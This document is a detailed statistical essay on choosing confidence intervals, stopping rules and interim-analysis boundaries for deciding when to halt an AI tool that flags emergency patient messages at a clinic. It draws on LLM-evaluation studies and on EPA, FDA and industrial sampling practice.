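The Jeffreys interval's 89% coverage is a problem because it occurs exactly at the clinic's limit. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% has a 7.7% chance of missing none of the 50 emergencies, and the Jeffreys interval then ends at 4.9%, just below the true rate. The Wilson interval's coverage falls short at a true rate of 2%, but its errors there make the tool look worse than it is. If the tool misses three or more emergencies, the interval lies entirely above the true rate. With 50 cases, the Wilson interval always extends to at least 7.1%, so it can't make a tool with a true rate below that look safer than it is.

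Three true rates are a narrow basis for choosing a method, and simulations cover many more. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) wrote *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem) for people who test large language models on small, specialised sets of questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). That makes 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the exercise five times with different random numbers. On each dataset they computed intervals by several methods, at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

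The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell short of their stated coverage, especially in the smaller samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all true rates as equally plausible came close to their stated coverage even on small samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than stated and so were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. They also found that the Wald and bootstrap intervals must be wider than those from the better methods to reach the same coverage.

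The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% understates how poorly the Wald interval performs in a safety test. When true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, only a tenth of them lie within five points of either end, where the interval performs worst. A developer of a medical tool deals almost entirely with rates in that tenth. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a check with the success rate fixed at 95%, which matches a 5% miss rate, and the methods performed in much the same way.

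In September 2026, Arawjo (2026) published a larger comparison, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He simulated tests to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free Python package for analysing small AI evaluations. For pass-or-fail data he used 12 true rates, from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for every combination of rate and sample size. Seven of the 12 rates are within ten points of 0% or 100%, so the simulation gives more weight to the extreme rates that matter here. He also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score.

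| Method (95% intervals) | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any combination | Average width | Average coverage on real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points | 95.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points | 97.5% |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points | 91.0% |

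The 16.6% coverage is about what one should expect from the smallest tests. A tool with an error rate of 2% gets through ten cases without an error about 82% of the time. The Wald and bootstrap intervals then shrink to the single point 0%, so only the remaining 18% of tests can cover the true rate. The same defect partly explains why these two methods' intervals are narrow on average, since zero-width intervals lower the average.

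The bootstrap's average coverage in the simulation improved slowly with more cases, from 69% at 15 cases to 88% at 50 and 91% at 100. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 cases and makes Wilson the default in evalstats. Wilson and Jeffreys are nearly tied in his figures, and he chose Wilson mostly for consistency, because the Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and the rest of his package follows the non-Bayesian tradition. For a halt rule with a 5% limit and 50 cases, the Jeffreys interval's weakness at that combination seems a better reason to choose Wilson.

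Theory and simulation mostly agree on interval width. *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002) compares the expected lengths of five approximate intervals. Agresti-Coull is always the longest. The other alternatives to Wald are similar to each other in length and shorter than Wald, except at rates near 0% and 100%. The clinic's whole working range falls within that exception, but Wald's shorter intervals there are a weakness because they have lower coverage.

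The Clopper-Pearson interval gets its extra coverage by being wider. Thulin (2013), in *The Cost of Using Exact Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, derived formulas for the added width and for the number of additional cases needed to offset it. In the evalstats simulation, the Clopper-Pearson interval was about 10% wider than Wilson's. Since the width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, a developer would need about a fifth more emergencies to make it as narrow as Wilson's. The clinic sees 200 emergencies a year, so it would collect ten more in under three weeks.

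### Coverage on average and coverage at every true rate

Most people who recommend the Wilson interval judge it by how close its coverage comes to 95% when averaged over many true rates. The traditional definition of a confidence interval is stricter and requires coverage of at least 95% at every possible true rate, as *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) points out. The Clopper-Pearson interval meets this definition but the Wilson interval doesn't, so someone who insisted on the definition could fairly object to calling Wilson's a 95% interval.

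Coverage averaged over true rates is a good criterion for a researcher who computes hundreds of intervals for different models and wants about 95% of them to contain the true rate. The clinic has one tool with one true miss rate. If coverage at that rate is 91%, better coverage at other rates does not protect the clinic's patients.

Wang proved in *Exact Confidence Coefficients of Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* that, for intervals that meet certain conditions, coverage is always lowest at a true rate equal to an endpoint of one of the possible intervals. With 50 cases, that leaves 100 rates to check, which a computer can do quickly. For the 95% Wilson interval, coverage falls to about 84% at a true miss rate of 0.35%. This dip didn't appear in the evalstats simulation because the lowest true rate it tested was 2%. Brown and colleagues had noticed such downward spikes near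 0% and 100% for both the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, found them disturbing, and proposed modified versions that remove them.

This dip in coverage is harmless for the message reader. A tool that misses 0.35% of emergencies is excellent, but it has a 16% chance of missing at least one of the 50. After one miss, the Wilson interval starts just above 0.35%, so it excludes the true rate and makes the tool look slightly worse than it is. Nobody would halt the tool because of this, since the interval still extends far below 5%. Whether a dip in coverage is dangerous depends on which end of the interval is wrong, and a single coverage figure doesn't show that.

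### One-sided bounds near zero

A developer who wants to show that a tool is safe enough often needs only the upper end of the interval, which shows how high the true miss rate could be. A one-sided 95% upper bound puts the entire 5% risk of error on that side. The formula is the same, with 1.645 in place of 1.96.

With no misses in 50, Wilson's one-sided upper bound is 2.71 ÷ 52.71, or 5.1%, and the exact bound is 5.8%. The difference matters most when the limit falls between the two bounds. If the first test set had contained 52 emergencies and the tool had caught them all, Wilson's bound would be 4.9%, within the clinic's 5% limit, while the exact bound would be 5.6%. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% has a 6.9% chance of catching all 52 and so getting a Wilson bound below its true rate. A developer who relied on Wilson's bound would think the risk of this error was at most 5%.

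The problem disappears if the developer uses the upper end of the ordinary two-sided 95% interval, which is a one-sided bound at 97.5%. With no misses in 50, Wilson's upper end is 7.13%, slightly above the exact 7.11%. The approximation is therefore slightly cautious at this confidence level, although it is too optimistic for a one-sided bound at 95%. With one, two or three misses, Wilson's upper end is a little below the exact one. A true rate just above it would produce that few misses at most 2.9% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%, a difference few developers would worry about.

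One-sided bounds are generally harder to get right than two-sided intervals, in which an error at one end can partly offset an error at the other. *Evaluating Alternative One Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* (2009) explains that a one-sided interval can be harder because the sampling distribution is skewed. Cai (2005), in *One-Sided Confidence Intervals in Discrete Distributions*, found a systematic bias in coverage in both the one-sided Wald interval and the one-sided version of Wilson's. The bias runs in the same direction over a broad range of true rates, so it is more than the fluctuation in coverage that whole-number counts cause.

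For rare errors, Wilson's lower bound is less reliable than the upper one. The number of misses has a long tail on the high side that the bell curve leaves out, so unusually bad tests are more common than Wilson's method assumes. Suppose the tool misses five of the 50. Wilson's one-sided 95% lower bound is 4.95%, but the exact one is only 4.0%. A tool with a true error rate of 4.9% misses five or more in about 10% of tests, and each time Wilson's lower bound is above the true rate. This happens twice as often as the 5% that a 95% bound should allow, so a developer who relies on the lower bound will overstate the evidence against such a tool too often. The same long tail makes the upper bound mostly cautious, apart from dips in coverage like the one at zero misses.

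### The rule of three

The exact upper bound has a simple form when there are no misses. If the true miss rate is p, a tool gets through n independent emergencies without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 therefore makes np about 3, so the upper bound is about 3 ÷ n, which is known as the rule of three. After 50 emergencies without a miss, the upper bound on the true miss rate is about 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, close to the exact 5.8%.

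By the same rule, a developer who wants to show that a miss rate is below some limit needs at least 3 ÷ limit cases, all without a miss. A limit of 5% requires about 60 emergencies (59 by the exact calculation), 2% requires 150, and 0.1%, the limit in strict safety standards, requires the 3,000 mentioned earlier. The clinic's first test set is therefore too small to establish a true rate below 5% by the exact one-sided method, however well the tool does, and the developer can work this out before anyone labels a message. For the upper end of a two-sided interval, 3.7 replaces 3, and the clinic needs 72 cases without a miss.

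The rule applies only if there are no misses. One miss raises the number of emergencies needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. A missed message still counts as a miss even if the developer retrains the tool on it and the tool then catches it.

### When to use the exact method

The Clopper-Pearson interval, the exact method, is the better choice for a tool that could leave a patient with chest pain waiting until morning. If the developer wants to tell the clinic that a tool over the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing, only the exact method makes that statement true at every true error rate. Bowyer and colleagues call the interval overly conservative, which is a reasonable objection when comparing language models, because an interval that is too wide can hide a real improvement and one that is slightly too narrow hurts nobody. For this tool, the exact method requires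 only a slightly larger test set. With no misses, its one-sided upper bound falls below 5% at 59 emergencies and Wilson's at 52, a difference of seven emergencies, which the clinic receives in about two weeks.

The exact method seems the safer choice when the decision depends on a one-sided bound, when the tool has made few or no errors, or when someone outside the team will rely on the stated confidence. For a two-sided 95% interval that describes how a test went, the Wilson interval is fine, usually tighter, and can be worked out on a calculator. SciPy, a free Python library, computes either one in a single line of code.

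"Exact" refers only to the binomial arithmetic. The method still assumes that the 50 emergencies are independent draws from those the tool will handle and that someone has judged each of them correctly. Bowyer and colleagues found that none of these simple intervals keeps its coverage when test questions come in related groups. If those assumptions fail, the resulting error may be larger than the difference between 5.1% and 5.8%.

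## Turning the interval into a decision to stop

If the tool misses three of the 50 emergencies, the 5% limit lies inside the Wilson interval, and somebody still has to decide whether to stop. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British body that accredits testing laboratories, defines a decision rule as an agreed process that covers both how to use a measured value and what part its uncertainty plays. The clinic could agree on either of two opposite rules:

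- **Rule A:** halt the tool only if the lower bound is above the limit.
- **Rule B:** halt the tool unless the upper bound is below the limit.

Rule A lets the tool run until somebody shows that it misses too many emergencies, while Rule B keeps it off until somebody shows that it misses few enough. With three misses, Rule A lets the tool continue because the lower bound of 2.1% is below 5%, and Rule B halts it because the upper bound of 16.2% is above 5%.

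If the clinic skipped the interval and compared the observed 6% directly with the limit, it would be using what laboratories call simple acceptance. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, warns that when a result falls on or near the limit, the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50%. The clinic's risk would be about the same, because a tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% misses three or more of 50 emergencies 46% of the time.

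### How often each rule errs

Both rules are easier to use as counts of misses. The Wilson interval leaves out the limit exactly when the number of misses is more than 1.96 standard deviations from the number expected at the limit. For n emergencies and a limit L, the two boundaries are therefore

n × L ± 1.96 × √( n × L × (1 − L) )

For 50 emergencies, the boundaries are 2.5 ± 3.0, or −0.5 and 5.5 misses. Rule A fires above the upper boundary, so it fires at six misses. A tool passes Rule B only if its misses fall below the lower boundary. No tool can have fewer than −0.5 misses, so Rule B halts every tool that the clinic tests on 50 emergencies. A tool with no misses passes only if the lower boundary is above zero, which requires n to be greater than 3.84 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or just under 73. The smallest test that a tool can pass under Rule B therefore has 73 emergencies. For 200 emergencies,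 the boundaries are 3.96 and 16.04, so Rule B allows at most three misses and Rule A fires at 17.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each count. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of exactly k misses in n independent emergencies is

n! ÷ ( k! (n − k)! ) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the true rate is 10%, twice the limit. In a test of 50, the chances of zero to five misses are 0.5%, 2.9%, 7.8%, 13.9%, 18.1% and 18.5%. They add up to about 62%, so Rule A fires in the other 38% of tests.

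Suppose Rule B is applied to 200 emergencies and the tool's true miss rate is 2%. The chances of zero, one, two and three misses are 1.8%, 7.2%, 14.6% and 19.6%, which add up to 43%, so the rule halts the tool 57% of the time. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of three or fewer misses is 86%, and the rule halts the tool 14% of the time.

Statisticians call the full set of these chances the rule's operating characteristic. Here is the chance that each rule halts the tool:

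| True miss rate | Rule A, 50 cases | Rule A, 200 cases | Rule B, 50 cases | Rule B, 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% | 14% |
| 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100% | 57% |
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 38% | 79% | 100% | over 99% |
| 15% | 78% | over 99% | 100% | over 99% |

Rule A rarely makes a false stop, but a clinic learns very little from a pass after 50 cases, because a tool with three times the tolerated miss rate also passes more than a fifth of the time. Rule B rarely misses a necessary stop, but it halts most tools whose miss rate is less than half the tolerated rate.

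### When the data settle neither

With 200 emergencies, up to three misses show that the tool is within the limit, and 17 or more show that it is over. A count from four to 16 shows neither. A tool with a true miss rate of 2% has a count in this range 57% of the time, and a tool at exactly 5% almost always does. Rules A and B differ only in this range, so a developer who chooses between them is deciding what happens when the count falls there.

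One option is to collect more cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Unified Guidance* (2009), a manual on groundwater statistics for waste sites, compares a confidence interval for a pollutant's concentration with a fixed standard. It recognises a violation only if the whole interval lies above the standard, and a successful clean-up only if the whole interval lies below. If the interval straddles the standard, the agency recommends further sampling, with a new interval after every one or two measurements. Checking repeatedly changes the chance of a wrong conclusion, which the next section covers. The agency adds that pooling old and new data makes sense only while the thing measured stays stable. If the developer retrains the message reader halfway through the test, the earlier results no longer describe the current tool.

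More cases may take a long time to arrive. In one of EPA's worked examples, four monthly measurements per well are enough to show that two wells exceed the standard of seven parts per billion for the pesticide aldicarb, because their lower bounds are 17 and 22. A test emergency provides less information than one of these measurements, because it shows only whether the tool caught it and not how far the result was from a standard.

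The clinic can also restrict use while it waits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a rule of this type for new diabetes drugs in 2008, after an analysis of 42 trials suggested that one diabetes drug, rosiglitazone, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. According to FDA (2018), companies had to compare heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug with those in a control group. Before applying for approval, they had to show that the upper bound of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was below 1.8, which ruled out an increase of 80% or more. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the drug could generally go on sale, but the company had to run a further trial to show that the bound was below 1.3. If the bound was already below 1.3, the company generally didn't need a further trial.

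This is Rule B with two limits, a loose one for entry and a strict one for staying. The loose limit takes much less data to meet. The makers of semaglutide planned a trial around at least 122 cardiovascular events to rule out a ratio of 1.8, while the large outcome trials of three other diabetes drugs recorded between 621 and 1,302. FDA also warned companies against relying on the upper bound alone, saying that a best estimate of a 50% increase wouldn't be reassuring even if the bound was below 1.8.

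The clinic could copy the design by allowing restricted use of the tool if the upper bound is below 15%, and full use only if it is below 5%. In restricted use, nurses would phone flagged patients at once but still read every other message as it arrives, so a miss would seldom delay anyone. The upper bound is 13.5% with two misses in 50 and 16.2% with three, so the first test set of 50 could qualify the tool for restricted use if the tool missed no more than two.

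Halting in the middle zone is the third option, and for a tool that nobody yet depends on it may be the simplest.

### Choosing the number of cases

A developer can work backwards from the errors that the clinic will tolerate. Factories have done this for decades when deciding from a sample whether to accept a batch of goods. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute NIST, works through a plan almost the same size as the clinic's, in which the factory tests 52 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. The plan accepts 98% of batches with a true defect rate of 2%, 74% of those with 5%, and 22% of those with 10%.

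To design a plan, NIST has the user name a good rate and a bad rate, and say how often the plan may get each one wrong. The number of cases n and the number of allowed misses c then have to satisfy two equations:

chance of c or fewer misses at the good rate = 1 − tolerated false stops

chance of c or fewer misses at the bad rate = tolerated missed stops

Because n and c are whole numbers, an exact solution is rare, so a computer searches for the smallest test that keeps both errors within their tolerances. Suppose the clinic wants at most a 10% chance of halting a tool that misses 2% of emergencies, and at most a 10% chance of passing one that misses 10%. The smallest such test uses 52 emergencies and passes the tool if it misses at most two. This test wrongly halts the 2% tool 8.6% of the time and wrongly passes the 10% tool 9.7% of the time.

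That is a far better balance than Rule A or Rule B achieves with so few cases, and the plan only requires counting. Comparing a bare miss rate to a limit is a problem because people usually do it without working out these figures. However, the plan guarantees nothing about rates in between. A tool with a true rate of 6%, which is over the limit, still passes 39% of the time.

A guarantee at the limit itself needs many more emergencies. For Rule B, the figures are:

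| Emergencies tested | Most misses allowed | Halts a 1% tool | Halts a 2% tool | Passes a 5% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 0 | 52% | 77% | 2.4% |
| 200 | 3 | 14% | 57% | 0.9% |
| 202 | 4 | 5% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 311 | 8 | under 1% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 389 | 11 | under 1% | 9% | 2.5% |

The clinic would wait about four months for 73 emergencies and almost two years for 389. A round number of cases can be a poor choice, as the second and third rows show. With 200 cases, the lower boundary is 3.96 misses, so four misses are just enough to stop the tool. With 202, the boundary is above four, and the chance of wrongly stopping a tool that misses 2% of emergencies falls from 57% to 38%, even though the tool is no better. The last column shows that the rule at 200 cases is stricter than the clinic had asked for.

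When planning a test under Rule A, the clinic needs to know how often the test will catch a bad tool. A test of 168 emergencies, with a halt at 14 misses, stops a tool with a 10% miss rate about 80% of the time. If the clinic can't get that many emergencies, EPA recommends fixing the chance of detection first and letting the rate of false stops rise as far as necessary. Most people instead fix the confidence level first and accept whatever chance of detection results, which EPA says can be negligible when measurements are few and highly variable. With 50 emergencies, halting at four misses instead of six raises the chance of stopping a tool with a 10% miss rate from 38% to 75%. It also raises the chance of halting a tool with a miss rate of exactly 5% from 4% to 24%, but a tool with a 2% miss rate is still halted only 2% of the time.

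ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, calls the error of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the error of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. These industrial labels fit the clinic imperfectly, because a false stop harms patients as well as the producer.

### Several limits at once

Suppose the clinic tests the tool on 50 emergencies from each of five groups and applies Rule A to each, halting the tool if any group reaches six misses. If the true miss rate is exactly 5% in every group, the chance of a halt rises from 4% with one group to 17% with five. The clinic could require seven misses instead, which would lower that chance to 6%. But a group with a true miss rate of 10% would then trigger a halt only 23% of the time, down from 38%.

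EPA had the same problem with sites that test many wells for many chemicals, and it decided against correcting for the number of tests at this stage. It reasoned that most chemicals at a polluted site are far below their standards, so they rarely cause a false alarm. When petrol chemicals leak, for instance, benzene is likely to be the only one near its limit. The clinic's figures support this. If the tool's true rate is 2% in all five groups, the chance that any of them reaches six misses is about 0.2%. Correcting for five tests would mainly protect tools whose true rate is right at the limit in every group, and it would put patients at greater risk in a group for whom the tool works badly.

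Under Rule B the tool has to pass every limit, so adding limits never makes a bad tool more likely to pass. A tool whose true rate exceeds one limit has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing that limit, however many others there are. But adding limits also makes the rule more likely to halt a good tool. With 311 emergencies from each of two groups, a tool with a true rate of 2% in both is halted 32% of the time, compared with 17% for one group. With four groups, it is halted more than half the time.

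A limit on false alarms causes much less trouble because there are so many harmless messages. With 9,800 a year, the interval around a 15% false alarm rate is about 1.4 percentage points wide, so Rules A and B nearly always agree.

### Who should have to prove what

The main argument for using Rule B before release is that the developer decides how many emergencies to test. Under Rule A, the developer can make a halt less likely by testing fewer. Cutting the test from 50 emergencies to ten lowers the chance of stopping a tool with a 10% error rate from 38% to 26%. Under Rule B, the developer gains by testing more. A halt at this stage also takes nothing away from patients, because nurses are already reading the messages.

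However, waiting for proof delays the benefits of a good tool. If the nurses overlook 8% of emergencies and the tool would overlook 2%, then over 311 emergencies the nurses will miss about 19 more than the tool would have. Restricted use avoids much of this loss, but some tools cannot be used in a restricted way.

The diabetes rule provoked the same argument. BioCentury's *Diabetes safety test* (2008) describes FDA's rule as a middle path between safety advocates, who wanted large outcome trials before any approval, and people who wanted to approve any drug that controlled blood sugar unless there was some sign of danger. Before 2008 there was often too little evidence to show such a sign. According to FDA, the files on three drugs it reviewed around that time contained 40, 38 and 18 cardiovascular events.

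By 2018, eight drugs had been through large trials under the rule. None had increased the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death, and some had reduced it. FDA withdrew the rule in a 2020 draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, after its advisers said that later trials should depend on signs of risk in a drug's own development instead of "a one-size-fits-all approach".

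Companies may have dropped riskier drugs early because they knew that Rule B's trials were coming. Results from the remaining drugs can't settle that, so they don't show that the eight expensive trials were unnecessary. The trials also found harms that the rule wasn't designed to catch, including more hospital stays for heart failure with saxagliptin and more amputations in another programme. FDA still asks for more evidence than it did in early 2008. It wants at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in the final phase of trials, with minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. It may also require a company to rule out a particular risk if there is a reason to suspect it. So a developer who argues for Rule A from this history should also accept a minimum amount of evidence that everyone must collect.

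AI companies have used reasoning similar to Rule B before release, though without a numerical bound. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model did not need them. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Both companies treated doubt as a reason for caution. Anthropic responded by adding safeguards, which shows that failing Rule B need not mean switching everything off. But outsiders can't tell from either statement how much evidence would have been enough.

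The case for Rule A is stronger after release. One mediocre test doesn't cancel the evidence from passing Rule B, and a false stop would itself do harm because nurses have arranged their day around the tool. EPA starts with Rule A for similar reasons. Clean-ups are expensive and difficult, so it wants positive evidence of a violation before ordering one.

Rule A is slow to stop a tool that has deteriorated. A tool whose miss rate has risen to 10% misses about 20 emergencies in a year, and after that year's 200 cases Rule A still has a 21% chance of leaving it on. Unlike EPA, FDA kept the burden on the company after approval, until the upper bound fell below 1.3. The difference seems reasonable, since those drugs had passed only the loose limit. Rule A is defensible for a tool that has passed the strict limit, provided that somebody keeps counting and that a result in the middle zone leads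 to restrictions.

Once a tool has been halted, the burden of proof should move back to its developer. EPA reverses its test after a well has exceeded the standard, treating the water as polluted until the upper bound of the interval falls below the standard. ITRC's *Project Life Cycle Stages*, guidance from a coalition of US state regulators, applies the same reversal to closing a clean-up site. EPA accepts a 5% to 10% chance of wrongly declaring a well clean, and is fairly indifferent to how often a clean well fails, because the operator can always take more samples. A developer who wants a halted tool back in use is in much the same position, since they can run more tests.

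### A specimen rule

The rule below uses the two-stage entry for a new tool, a yearly check based on Rule A, and Rule B again after a halt. It also limits false alarms to 15%, which would mean about four wasted calls a day.

A tool with a 2% error rate fails the first test 8% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate passes into restricted use 11% of the time. Full use requires another 311 emergencies, or about 19 months. A tool gets two attempts at this stage, so one with an error rate of exactly 5% has about a 5% chance of passing, and one with a 2% rate fails both attempts about 3% of the time. In a yearly check, a tool with a 10% error rate stays in full use less than 1% of the time.

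1. **Errors.** A miss is an emergency that the tool fails to flag at a cut-off of 0.3. A false alarm is a harmless message that it flags. Two physicians who can't see the tool's output decide which messages are emergencies.
2. **Limits.** The tool may miss at most 5% of emergencies and flag at most 15% of harmless messages.
3. **First test.** The tool processes 50 emergencies that the developer has never used, along with the harmless messages from the same period. If it misses three or more, or flags more than 15% of the harmless messages, it stays off. Otherwise restricted use begins. Nurses phone flagged patients at once and read every other message as it arrives.
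4. **Full use.** The physicians count again after 311 new emergencies. If the tool has missed eight or fewer and is within the false alarm limit, nurses may leave unflagged messages until the next morning. If it has missed 24 or more, the clinic turns it off that day. After any other result, restricted use continues for one more set of 311. If the tool doesn't qualify for full use then, the clinic turns it off.
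5. **Yearly check.** In full use, the physicians count after every 200 emergencies. With ten misses or fewer, full use continues. With 11 to 16, or too many false alarms, the tool returns to restricted use and starts rule 4 again. With 17 or more misses, the clinic turns it off that day.
6. **Spanish messages.** Nurses read every Spanish message as it arrives until the tool has qualified for full use on Spanish emergencies alone. The developer may collect these from other clinics.
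7. **Decisions.** The medical director, who had no part in building or choosing the tool, applies these counts. Nobody totals the misses before a set is complete. The director may halt the tool at any time for another reason. The director may override a halt only for a proven fault in the test, and must sign a written explanation and repeat the test within two weeks.
8. **Restart.** After a halt, the tool begins again at rule 3 with new emergencies. So does any new version of the tool, and any version with a new cut-off.

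## Checking the data more than once

Under the specimen rule, nobody totals the misses until a set is complete, which takes a year in the yearly check. If a bad update makes the tool miss one emergency in five, it will miss about 40 before anyone counts. The clinic would like to count more often, but then the error rates calculated for a single count would no longer apply.

### Why every look adds risk

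A 95% interval computed once excludes the true rate in about 5% of tests. If the clinic computes a new interval at every interim look and halts the tool at the first bad one, a sound tool has to pass every look to stay in use. One unlucky stretch is enough to stop it, and the clinic then never collects the good results that would have corrected the impression.

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how repeated looks at accumulating data raise the chance of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the standard figures for a test with a 5% error rate at each look. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 53% with 1,000. With no limit on looks, a false alarm is certain. Five tests on separate batches would give 23%. The figure for five looks at accumulating data is lower because each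 look includes the earlier cases, so the results tend to agree.

Suppose the clinic applies Rule A (halt if the lower bound is above 5%) after every 40 emergencies, or five times a year. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% then has a 10% chance of being halted within the year, compared with 2% if the clinic checks only once, at the end of the year. Checking after every emergency is much worse. The lower bound of the Wilson interval for one miss in three emergencies is 6%, so any miss among the first three would halt the tool. That alone would halt 14% of tools with a true miss rate of exactly 5%.

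Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that investigators in 33 of them had analysed the results while the trial was running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

### Boundaries for a planned number of looks

The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the risks add up to the intended total. Statisticians call these group sequential designs. Each compares a test statistic z with a stopping boundary. For x misses in n emergencies and a limit of 5%, the statistic is

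z = (x − 0.05n) ÷ √(0.0475n)

which is the same distance from the expected count, in standard deviations, that Rule A compares with 1.96.

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. For five looks it is 2.41, which corresponds to a significance level of 1.58% each time instead of 5%. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. At look k of five it is

2.04 × √(5 ÷ k)

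The third design, named after Haybittle and Peto, uses the same very strict boundary at every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the strict boundary as 3.5, while Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, use a significance level of 0.1%, which corresponds to a boundary of about 3.3.

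The table shows each boundary and, in brackets, the number of misses that would halt the clinic's tool. The last two rows come from binomial probabilities.

| Emergencies so far | Rule A, uncorrected | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.96 (5) | 2.41 (6) | 4.56 (9) | 3.5 (7) |
| 80 | 1.96 (8) | 2.41 (9) | 3.23 (11) | 3.5 (11) |
| 120 | 1.96 (11) | 2.41 (12) | 2.63 (13) | 3.5 (15) |
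| 160 | 1.96 (14) | 2.41 (15) | 2.28 (15) | 3.5 (18) |
| 200 | 1.96 (17) | 2.41 (18) | 2.04 (17) | 1.96 (17) |
| Chance of halting a 5% tool within the year | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Chance of halting a 20% tool at the first look | 92% | 84% | 41% | 71% |

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary uses the same threshold at every look, halting the tool if misses exceed the expected number by more than 6.3. That excess is very large when the clinic expects two misses but modest when it expects ten.

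These boundaries allow a total error risk of 5% across both directions. The clinic halts only for too many misses, so its risk of halting by mistake should be 2.5%. The real figures are higher because the boundaries rely on the bell curve and so have the same weakness as Wilson's lower bound. A developer with so few misses should check the boundary with exact probabilities before adopting it.

Stricter boundaries also change what a team may conclude at the end. Pocock applied his boundary to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five looks at the data. At the last look, the difference in tumour shrinkage was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the 1.58% level his boundary required, so he called the apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive".

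### Harm and benefit need different boundaries

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries became popular in trials that test whether a drug works. DeMets and Lan explain why a large trial of the heart drug propranolol used them in the late 1970s. The final boundary is close to 1.96, so the trial needs hardly any extra patients. The early boundaries are also hard to cross, which makes sense when events are few and the first patients may not resemble later ones. If the drug works, the trial merely takes longer to show it.

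But waiting for equally strong evidence of harm exposes more people to that harm. In the table, a tool that misses one emergency in five has a 59% chance of passing the first O'Brien-Fleming check, after about ten weeks of use, but only a 16% chance of passing the first Pocock check.

Some trials use separate stopping boundaries for benefit and harm. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine, hydroxychloroquine and an antiviral combination, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, scheduled looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. The boundaries for benefit were z-scores of 4.33, 2.96 and 2.36. For serious adverse events they were 2.37, 2.37 and 2.36, because the trial was not meant to prove harm definitively. If there were no real difference, a z-score beyond 4.33 in the harmful direction would occur about once in 130,000 first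 looks, and one beyond 2.37 about once in 110.

Whether a looser boundary is justified depends on how much harm a false stop would do. Ciolino and colleagues argue that it can be hard, or even impossible, to interpret a safety signal without knowing how much good the treatment does. The clinic likewise has to consider how well the nurses perform without the tool when it weighs the harm of a false stop. It could use the Pocock counts to return the tool to restricted use and the O'Brien-Fleming counts to switch it off. Crossing the first boundary by chance would then take up nurses' time but leave the tool's warnings in place.

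### Looks that nobody planned

Group sequential boundaries assume evenly spaced looks, fixed in number before the test. But a patient may complain after 70 emergencies, and the medical director will want to count that day. Lan and DeMets solved this problem with alpha spending. Alpha is the total risk of a false stop, and a spending function fixes how much of it the clinic may have used after any fraction t of the planned data. For a total of 5%, DeMets and Lan give two functions that imitate the older boundaries:

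Pocock type: 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien-Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(1.96 ÷ √t)

Here Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. Halfway through the data, the first function allows 3.1 of the five percentage points to be used, and the second allows 0.6.

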